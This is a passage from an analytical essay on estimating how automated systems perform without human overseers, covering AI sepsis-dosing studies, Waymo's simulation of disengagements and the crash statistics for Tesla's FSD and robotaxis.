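A limit on Γ can also exclude a good overseer by assumption. Suppose a doctor always treats patients who look grey and treats half of the others, and the record doesn't mention color. The log then seems to have overlap, since it contains treated and untreated patients with the same recorded facts. But the odds of treatment for a grey patient are infinite, so no finite Γ is large enough. Every untreated patient in the log is one who didn't look grey, so an analyst can't learn from them what would happen to a grey patient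 without treatment.

A cautious learner can avoid actions that the log doesn't cover, but this helps only if the remaining actions are safe. Finding out what happens without the staff's intervention requires other evidence, such as a reliable model of the body or a trial in which withholding the treatment is ethical.

### Tests with clinicians

Komorowski and colleagues called for trials with real-time data and expected doctors to keep making the final judgement. Later experiments have often treated the AI Clinician as a source of advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggested doses affected what doctors prescribed. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) also examined how clinicians respond to the system's recommendations, because a recommendation has an effect only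 if someone follows it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work.

In these written-scenario studies, the clinician can disregard the program. The studies can show whether its advice changes prescriptions, but they can't establish whether the learned policy would improve survival, with or without a doctor's supervision, because no real patient is treated.

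Prospective evidence from hospitals is easier to find for sepsis alerts, which warn staff that a patient may have sepsis but leave the treatment to them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one alert system, TREWS, with more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Clinicians' hidden judgement may have affected this comparison, because they decided which alerts to act on. Another widely used alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, did poorly in independent tests and detected only a third of cases.

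A bedside trial of a learned dosing policy would also need a way for doctors to overrule it, at least at first. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without the program could show whether doctors do better with its advice. The result would still reflect the policy's performance under doctors' supervision, so the researchers would need a log that records the time of every dose change and the doctor's reason for any departure from the advice.

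## Waymo's test miles and the simulated absence of the operator

A self-driving test car can record nearly everything it did, including the moment the person in the driver's seat took over, whereas a hospital record rarely shows how staff adjusted a drip between two entries. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has used such recordings from its cars to estimate what they would have done if nobody had taken over.

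*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct published attempt to estimate what a safety record would have been without the human overseer. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles that cars drove with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The researchers, all Waymo employees, counted every contact between a car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. They also counted contacts that, according to their simulation, would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

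### How the simulation removes the operator

The simulation starts at a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues give the software the sensor recordings and the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before that moment, then calculate how the software would have steered and braked over the next few seconds. They use the software version that was driving at the time. Waymo's developers learned from the 2019 disengagements when they wrote later versions, so a newer version would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.

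Next, they check whether the car's simulated path overlaps the recorded position of any other road user. An overlap suggests a collision but does not prove one, because other people might have behaved differently if the operator had not stepped in. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross, so she takes over and keeps up the speed, and the driver behind does not brake. In the simulation, the software slows the car and the recorded car behind appears to hit it, although the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

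Where the paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other person's recorded movement with movement predicted by a model of how people avoid collisions. The modeled driver notices something unexpected, responds after a delay, and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo fitted these models to recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for truck drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and others. If the two still collide, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

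### What the operators prevented

The cars touched something 20 times, and the simulation predicted a contact after each of 27 other disengagements. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a harder impact if she had not. Schwall and colleagues count these two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In the eight most severe, 3 actual and 5 simulated, at least one vehicle's airbag went off or probably would have.

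| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In the simulation, crossing and turning vehicles cause the largest group of collisions, but a log of actual contacts alone would suggest that the cars' main problem was being hit from behind and that crossing traffic was nearly harmless. An operator can brake when someone pulls out ahead of her but can do little about a driver approaching too fast from behind, so her help changes the kinds of collisions in the log as well as their number.

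Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user, such as running a red light. In the most severe simulated collision, another driver turned left across the car's path. The software began braking just before the intersection and slowed the car by only 12 miles per hour before the impact. But four of the simulated collisions point to a weakness in the software. In each, the car had signaled and was slowing for a right turn where a lane was splitting or two lanes had just merged, and another car tried to pass it on the right. The software turned anyway in the simulation. On the road, the operators took over all four times, so the actual record contains no collision of this kind.

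Waymo's operators prevented 27 of the 46 actual and simulated contacts in supervised driving, or 59 per cent. The claim that they prevented 62 per cent of crashes comes from dividing the 29 simulated contacts by all 47 contacts. But one of the 18 actual contacts happened in driverless operation, with no operator there to prevent it, and in two of the simulated contacts the operator reduced the impact but did not prevent it. "Crashes" is also a strong word for a total that includes people walking into a parked or stopped car.

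The cars had 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles with operators, or about 3.1 per million miles. The simulation predicts 46 contacts over the same miles without operators, or about 7.5 per million, which is 2.4 times as many. Operators prevented or made less severe five of the seven airbag-level collisions counted for the supervised miles.

### How far to trust the simulated seconds

The simulation predicted no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements. If that share refers to the same miles, the 29 predicted contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements. If the simulation wrongly predicted no contact in one of every thousand, it missed about as many contacts as it predicted. The estimate of 7.5 therefore depends heavily on the thousands of disengagements that looked harmless, but Schwall and colleagues describe only those that ended in a contact.

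The order of the steps may also bias the count downward. The researchers apply the model of human behavior only after they find an overlap with the recorded movements, so the model can remove a predicted contact but can't add one. Suppose an operator brakes and a cyclist stays where she is in response. If the car had kept going, she might have swerved into its path, but the simulation uses her recorded position and finds no overlap. The check also relies on the recorded positions of other road users, so it can't predict a collision with someone the sensors never detected.

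The model produces a single human response for each situation. Real response times vary, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can decide whether a collision happens. Suppose that in each of 100 disengagements, the driver of the car behind has just enough time to brake if he reacts as the model predicts, but one driver in ten would react too late. The simulation then predicts no collisions, while the expected number is ten. It can also predict too many collisions if the modeled driver is slower than most real ones. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each outcome a probability, which would account for both kinds of error.

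The researchers sometimes had to judge how a person would have behaved. Late one night, a test car met a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane. In the simulation, the software stops the car completely, and the other vehicle hits it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. An alert driver might have swerved, and the simulation would then have recorded no collision.

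The simulation covers only a few seconds after each disengagement. This is long enough when the car is about to hit something, but if an operator takes over well before a confusing construction site, the simulation can end before the car reaches it. The simulation also leaves out any second impact, such as one with a car in the next lane. Schwall and colleagues argue that this omission matters little, because the first impact was at least as severe as any later one in 99 per cent of comparable police-reported collisions between vehicles and in 95 per cent of the fatal ones.

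Outside researchers can't easily repeat the analysis, because Waymo owns the models of human behavior. Waymo does check the simulated car against closed-course tests, for example to confirm that it brakes like the real one, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). But no published study appears to have checked the predicted contacts against later events.

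The driverless miles in the same paper are too few for such a check. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 miles would produce about half a contact on average, and there was one. But a single event is compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million. The researchers also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include this collision, which was transparent but makes the rate look higher.

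*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) covers a larger driverless record, Waymo's first million miles without an operator. It reports 20 contacts, more than twice the simulated rate. None caused a reported injury, and only two were comparable to the collisions in a national database of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The difference in rates is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove the simulation wrong, because the two records cover different years, software versions and streets. The paper explains how the two data sets differ but does not use one to test the other.

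Schwall and colleagues at Waymo caution that some of the predicted collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements they counted as harmless might have ended in a collision if another driver had been distracted. They consider 6.1 million miles enough to detect fairly large differences in the rate of minor contacts but too few to estimate the rate of severe ones. They also warn against treating the operators as typical drivers. Waymo chooses people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness, and they can give their full attention to watching for danger.

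Despite these weaknesses, a developer needs some estimate of this kind before it first removes the operator, because no driverless record exists yet. Favaro and colleagues describe a gradual shift in which a company relies on supervised miles and simulation before deployment, then increasingly on observed driverless miles as they accumulate.

### Why disengagement counts can't replace the simulation

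California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements. Journalists and companies often summarize these reports with a single figure, the average distance between disengagements. In early 2019, Waymo announced that its figure had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles.

Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) why disengagements are a "messy statistic". Companies train their operators to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many disengagements are unnecessary. In others, another driver is at fault, or the car does something unwanted on an empty road. Only some would have led to a contact, ranging from a scratch to a death. The software also switches itself off when an internal check fails, often with no danger to anyone. Templeton recommends replaying each event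 in a simulator, as Waymo does.

Two companies could therefore report the same number of disengagements even if one's cars are much less safe. For example, each might report 100, but 50 of the first company's would have ended in a collision if the operator hadn't taken over, compared with only one of the second's. A falling count also doesn't prove that the software has improved, since the company may have moved its tests to easier roads.

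California also counts only certain safety-related disengagements, while Schwall and colleagues count every end of automated mode. Their figures work out to at least one disengagement for about every 210 miles in Arizona, compared with one for every 11,000 in the California report. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference in definition.

Treating every disengagement as a crash gives the override-rate bound from the worked example. That bound is correct but of little use, because for the Arizona miles it would be more than 4,700 crashes per million miles, over 600 times the simulated figure.

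### The record with nobody at the wheel

Direct evidence of how a system performs on its own has to come from cars that drive without an operator, but comparing them with supervised cars doesn't measure how much the operators helped. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had fewer crashes per mile than the supervised test cars of all companies taken together. The study suggests that supervised testing includes immature systems as well as mature ones, and companies remove the operator only when they think the software is ready, so the difference in crash rates doesn't show that operators cause crashes.

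Most studies therefore compare driverless cars with human drivers. According to Waymo's safety hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (without a human driver) in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent rarer. These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

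The reduction varies by type of crash. The table compares the number of injury-causing crashes Waymo's cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
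| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where the 2020 simulation without an operator produced the most collisions. The 2020 data, which combine actual and simulated collisions, include 5 angled collisions severe enough to set off an airbag in 6.1 million miles, or 0.8 per million. The rider-only data include 12 crashes this severe at intersections, or 0.04 per million. The first rate is about twenty times the second, though the two categories do not match exactly and five events are a small sample.

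One likely reason is that Waymo used the operators' interventions to improve the software. Schwall and colleagues explain that the company adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios and tests new versions of the software against that library. If the developers taught the software to handle situations where operators had taken over, the cars can now make those corrections themselves. The difference could also appear if the simulation predicted too many angled collisions, and the published figures cannot separate the two explanations.

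Peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint on driverless-car crashes, reports that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found a rate of injury-causing crashes 80 per cent below the human rate.

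Unequal reporting complicates any such comparison, a problem Favaro and colleagues call a "credibility paradox". A driverless car's sensors detect the slightest touch, while human drivers don't report most minor bumps to the police. Severe crashes appear reliably in human records, but driverless cars have had too few of them for firm conclusions. Waymo's injury comparison adjusts for underreporting by assuming that human drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes.

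Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the problem differently. They work outside Waymo, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the written descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 per cent of these to the police.

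Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance, the true reduction probably lies between 60 and 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Austin had too little data for a useful figure. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this difference could be due to chance.

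The study is a preprint, and answering its central question requires subjective judgement. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, which makes the result more cautious, but they could not match every driving condition. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no data on how many miles either group drove on such roads.

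Injury figures are also hard to interpret because driverless cars often carry nobody. Waymo's car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California had no passenger. A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk, which lowers the injury rate even if the software drives no better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

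Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare, and Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about them. The human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about six in 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, and in none of them did the Waymo appear to be at fault. In the earliest, which Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates to January 2025, a Tesla driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that struck an empty Waymo car. One of the three happened in August 2026, after the period that the 271 million miles cover, which leaves two. Even if the list is complete, a fleet with the human rate would have two or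 fewer fatal crashes in that distance about 6 per cent of the time.

Waymo therefore still relies partly on simulation for fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results again depend on simulating seconds of driving that nobody observed.

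The predictions of 2020 are also hard to test without a supervised crash rate, which Teoh and colleagues could not calculate. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 25 happened outside driverless operation. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by year and city, but not its supervised mileage for the same period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's announcement of the study, notes that federal rules do not require companies to report their mileage or whether a human driver was present. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage reports for each location that separate driverless from supervised driving.

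### The people who still help from a distance

A rider-only car has nobody at the wheel, but in an unusual or difficult situation its software can contact a remote employee, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says it has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped the company expand safely. In answering whether its cars are really autonomous, Waymo also says that an independent audit found the program in line with industry practice.

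Remote assistance is different from *remote operation*, in which a person steers and brakes the car from elsewhere. An operator in the driver's seat can brake as soon as she sees a cyclist, even if the software has not detected the cyclist. A remote assistant whom the software has to contact first is unlikely to prevent a collision with that cyclist. He is more likely to help with slower problems, such as a blocked road or an unclear signal from a police officer, where a wrong decision could put the car in danger later. The low rate of collisions at intersections is therefore good evidence about the software itself, since most of those collisions leave no time to contact an assistant.

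The rider-only record still measures the software and the remote staff together. Waymo's crash comparisons do not separate miles with remote help from miles without it. As with the safety driver in the worked example, the record applies to a larger fleet only if the staff respond as well as before.

Outside researchers can't separate the two with federal data either. The reports that Teoh and colleagues studied list the operator type as "none" for Waymo's driverless crashes, although Waymo uses remote assistance. For driverless crashes of Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, they list a remote operator or assistant without specifying which. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government carefully define remote operators and remote assistants, record them separately, and require companies to report who or what was controlling the car immediately before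 each impact.

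## Tesla's supervised driving record and its robotaxis

Tesla sells car owners a driver-assistance feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, but the owner has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla cites these owners' low collision rate as evidence that FSD is safer than human driving, although each owner is supervising the car and can take over at any moment. Since June 2025 the company has also run robotaxis, at first with an employee on board to supervise and later without one.

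### Tesla's case for FSD

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Its November 2025 figures showed about 5 million miles of FSD driving in North America per major collision and about 1.5 million per minor one, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025). *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) and *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* (Villpress) quote the major-collision figures by road type.

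| Miles per major collision | Highways | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 8.9 million | 2.9 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 1.5 million | 505,000 |

Tesla summed this up as seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. By November 2026 it was claiming nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog critical of the company.

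Tesla estimates the US average by dividing the miles travelled by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. The government data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the split from its own cars when driven manually. It concedes that such assumptions may raise or lower the average, and that an estimated 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police.

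Tesla considers the comparison with its own hand-driven cars more direct, because the same sensors record both groups. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features. FSD's rate of major collisions was 69 per cent lower on main roads, 50 per cent on city streets and 40 per cent on small local roads.

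On the same page, Tesla concedes that these comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It acknowledges a possible selection effect, because owners may switch FSD on when the road is easy and drive themselves when it isn't. It describes the results as associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

### Faults in the comparison

In May 2026, Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 of them called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Reuters also found that Tesla had shown its statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators while seeking approval for FSD (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026).

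Tesla's largest error was comparing its own airbag crashes with a national count of crashes that needed a tow truck, many of which set off no airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former government crash statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes in both groups. An earlier claim that Teslas with driver assistance go ten times as far between crashes shrank to about three times. Benedetti doesn't accept that figure either, because the comparison has other faults. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment.

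Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares FSD with Teslas driven by hand. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features covered about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with 8.9 million for FSD, which reduces FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Koopman doubts even that figure, since owners who use FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads. He also knows of fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the impact had destroyed the car's equipment. He points readers to a similar analysis by another researcher, Noah Goodall.

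The mix of roads also inflates the headline figure of seven times, which is higher than the advantage on either highways (5.9) or other roads (5.7). This is because owners drove about 64 per cent of their FSD miles on highways, where major collisions are rarer, compared with 46 per cent for hand-driven Teslas. If both groups had driven the hand-driven mix of roads, the same collision rates on each type of road would give a ratio of about 5.8.

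Another dispute is over which crashes to attribute to FSD. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, which it says allows for the time drivers need to notice a danger and take over. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, the federal rule covers the crash but Tesla's FSD count leaves it out.

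### The driver's share of the record

Even if Tesla corrected all of this and chose at random before each trip whether the owner could use FSD, the results would show only whether people crash less with FSD than without it. An owner deciding whether to switch it on needs to know that, but it doesn't measure how FSD performs by itself, because both groups of cars would have a driver. Ten of the researchers made this point to Reuters, saying that Tesla is comparing average human drivers with other human drivers who have FSD to help them.

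When an owner brakes for a pedestrian whom FSD has missed, there is no collision, and the trip adds miles to FSD's record. If c is the share of would-be major collisions that owners prevent, and taking over never causes one, then

standalone miles per major collision = supervised miles per major collision × (1 − c)

On non-highway roads, the published rate for supervised FSD is one major collision every 2.9 million miles. If owners prevent half of the major collisions, FSD alone would have one every 1.45 million miles. If they prevent 99 per cent, it would have one every 29,000 miles. If they prevent more than about 83 per cent, FSD alone would do worse than the average American driver, even by Tesla's generous baseline. The published collision rates are compatible with any of these percentages.

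Owners prevent some crashes. Tesla employs hundreds of people in Utah to label video from its cars. Two former employees told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks, though Reuters did not see the videos. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often this happens.

Tesla itself makes much the same argument to regulators. On its European page, it attributes the low collision rates to the combination of the software, the driver's ability to take over, and the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. It calls judging FSD on its maneuvers alone "a fundamental mischaracterization". This is a fair description of a supervised system, so the collision rates can't support letting drivers stop paying attention. Yet in November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would look closely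 at its safety statistics and then let owners text while FSD drove. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed owners to do this.

The European page also reports 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Tesla's engineering drivers supervised those miles. American owners have one minor collision every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, the European testing would produce about half a collision on average, so zero was a likely result even if FSD performed no better in Europe than in America.

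### Removing the monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Each car was an ordinary Model Y with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Other employees watched remotely, and both they and the monitors could take control.

Tesla counts its driverless record from 22 January 2026, when it began running cars with no employee on board. *Tesla Robotaxi Filosu 1,6 Milyon Kilometreyi Güvenli Şekilde Tamamladı*, a Turkish news report, describes an intermediate step in which the employees monitoring the cars followed in other vehicles. A Reuters reporter still saw monitors in some Austin cars that spring. The service reached Dallas and Houston in April and later Orlando, Tampa and Miami. By September, Tesla had removed the monitors from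 most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

On 3 September 2026 Tesla opened public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that by early December Tesla was running Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas and planned to start in Miami on the 12th.

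### Crashes and miles at each stage

Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 in Austin, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). By late November the total was 43, covering crashes up to September. According to Motorhead's count of the NHTSA files, 19 of these involved cars with a human monitor and 24 involved driverless cars.

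NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage, so every crash rate depends on Tesla's figures or on estimates. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles by November 2025 and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, explains that the second figure is extrapolated from a chart in Tesla's quarterly results. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, used only about 500,000 miles for the nine crashes up to November and got one crash per 55,000 miles. Using 700,000 miles gives one per 78,000. Paid miles may also understate the total, because some of the reported crashes happened on trips without passengers.

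| Stage | Who could step in | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Monitor in the car; remote operator | 14 | 800,000 (estimate) | 17.5 (9.6 to 29) |
| 22 January to September 2026 | Remote operator | 24 | Nearly 2 million (from Tesla's figures) | 12 (7.7 to 18) |

The intervals show which true rates are compatible with so few crashes, assuming the mileage is exact. They overlap widely. The driverless rate could be about a third of the monitored rate or about 1.3 times as high, so the counts can't show whether crashes became more or less frequent. The table omits five crashes that monitored cars had after mid-January, because Tesla has not published the miles those cars drove. At least one car may also be in the wrong row. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026),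 an article written partly with AI, reports that a monitor was aboard a Cybercab that hit a pothole in August, but Motorhead appears to count that car as driverless.

Minor contacts are reported unequally for robotaxis and human drivers, a problem that also complicated Waymo's record. This makes unsound the comparison in several news reports, which concluded from the first 14 crashes that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as human drivers. In Tesla's 43 crash reports, the median speed before impact was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026).

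Eight crashes up to September involved Cybercabs. Four happened in the Austin service at 5 miles per hour or less, and in two of those another vehicle hit the Cybercab. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, including one at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia highway. NHTSA files these four under driver assistance, and Tesla has withheld the descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver or the software was at fault. Tesla hasn't published separate mileage for Cybercabs. Even if it had, the crash rate in service would be uncertain, because four crashes are compatible with an expected number from about 1 to 10.

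### Tesla's claim of zero injuries

Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Tesla claimed "zero incidents" for its driverless cars. This fits the NHTSA data, in which the first driverless crash dates from May. By July Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. Its head of AI software explained that other road users had hit its stationary cars, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. EVwire (2026) describes two such cases from June, one at a red light in Austin and one involving a parked car in Dallas.

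Tesla's own robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. It lists no airbag deployments, no pedestrians or cyclists hit, and nobody injured by a robotaxi. Tesla estimates that over the same distance, human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries, 4.1 with airbag deployments and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist.

If the cars had airbag crashes at the human rate, the chance of seeing none would be less than 2 per cent, so their absence is some evidence of safety. The record provides almost no evidence of safety for pedestrians and cyclists, because a fleet that hit them at the human rate would still have a 59 per cent chance of hitting none.

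Tesla reports zero injuries, but it counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla left out one case in which a collision pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and a person in the third vehicle went to hospital. NHTSA's data do include a driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers includes injuries in collisions that others began, the two figures don't measure the same thing.

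Tesla's estimate for human drivers must also be based on the kinds of roads its robotaxis use. According to AutoGuide, the robotaxis stay off highways and mostly drive in parking lots and on slow streets, where people have fewer severe crashes per mile than on faster roads. A benchmark for all roads would make the robotaxis look safer than they are.

### Crashes while a remote operator drove

Unlike Waymo's remote staff, Tesla's can steer, brake and accelerate the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while remote operators were driving. In July 2025 a monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator sped the car up, drove it over the curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a monitor aboard and no passengers.

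Motorhead found three more in the later reports. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. All five reports still list the automated system as engaged, and two leave the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. Only the written description shows that a person was at the controls. Anyone who analyzed only the coded fields would attribute a human operator's driving to the software, which here makes the software look worse than it was.

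Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, points out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable because companies file these reports only after a crash, which excludes any takeover in which a remote operator freed a stuck car without hitting anything. The five crashes show that remote driving can cause harm, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm it prevents.

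The two successive stages therefore differ less than the word "driverless" suggests. The monitors left, but the remote operators stayed.

### Why a rise in crashes would not settle the question

Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. The fleet was also growing quickly, and on these figures crashes per mile fell, although Motorhead reads the monthly counts as a decline in safety. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July, a million by 3 September and, by Motorhead's account, nearly 2 million by the end of that month. That works out to roughly 24 crashes per million miles up to July, 15 in August and 6 in September, though the mileage dates don't line up exactly with the crash counts.

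Even a rise in crashes per mile could have several causes besides the loss of the monitors. The service grew from one city to six, and a software version tuned to Austin may do worse in Orlando. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla had labeled video of the Austin zone for months before the launch and had trained the software on particular streets there. Crash reports do not record this human help either, and four of the former employees said Tesla could not provide it on a broad scale.

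Night driving is another possible cause. In early September the cars ran until 10 p.m., in October until midnight in Austin, and by mid-November around the clock. Tesla also introduced the Cybercab and changed its software during the year. Reporting affects the crash count too, because a Cybercab crash goes into a different federal file if a test driver is behind the wheel. If Tesla replaced test drives with driverless ones, its robotaxi crash count could rise without any change in how the cars drive.

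A fall in crashes would be just as ambiguous. Suppose the monitors had prevented half of the crashes in the first stage. The early software alone would then have had 35 crashes per million miles, and if later versions cut that rate by two-thirds, the driverless rate would be about 12, as in the table. If the monitors had prevented nothing, later versions would have had to cut the software's crash rate by only a third to reach the same figure. Tesla presumably removed monitors first where it trusted the cars most, which would lower the driverless rate further.

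### The data that would settle it

Tesla would first have to publish its mileage by city, vehicle, software version and time of day, and state for each mile whether a monitor was in the car, in a following car or absent. It would also have to list every intervention during the monitored miles. After the first four months, Jacobs noted in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* that Tesla had released no figures on how often monitors intervened. Tesla evidently has some of this information, since former employees recall screens in the Utah office that showed the miles between driver interventions for FSD. One of them said the figure went up and down without consistent improvement.

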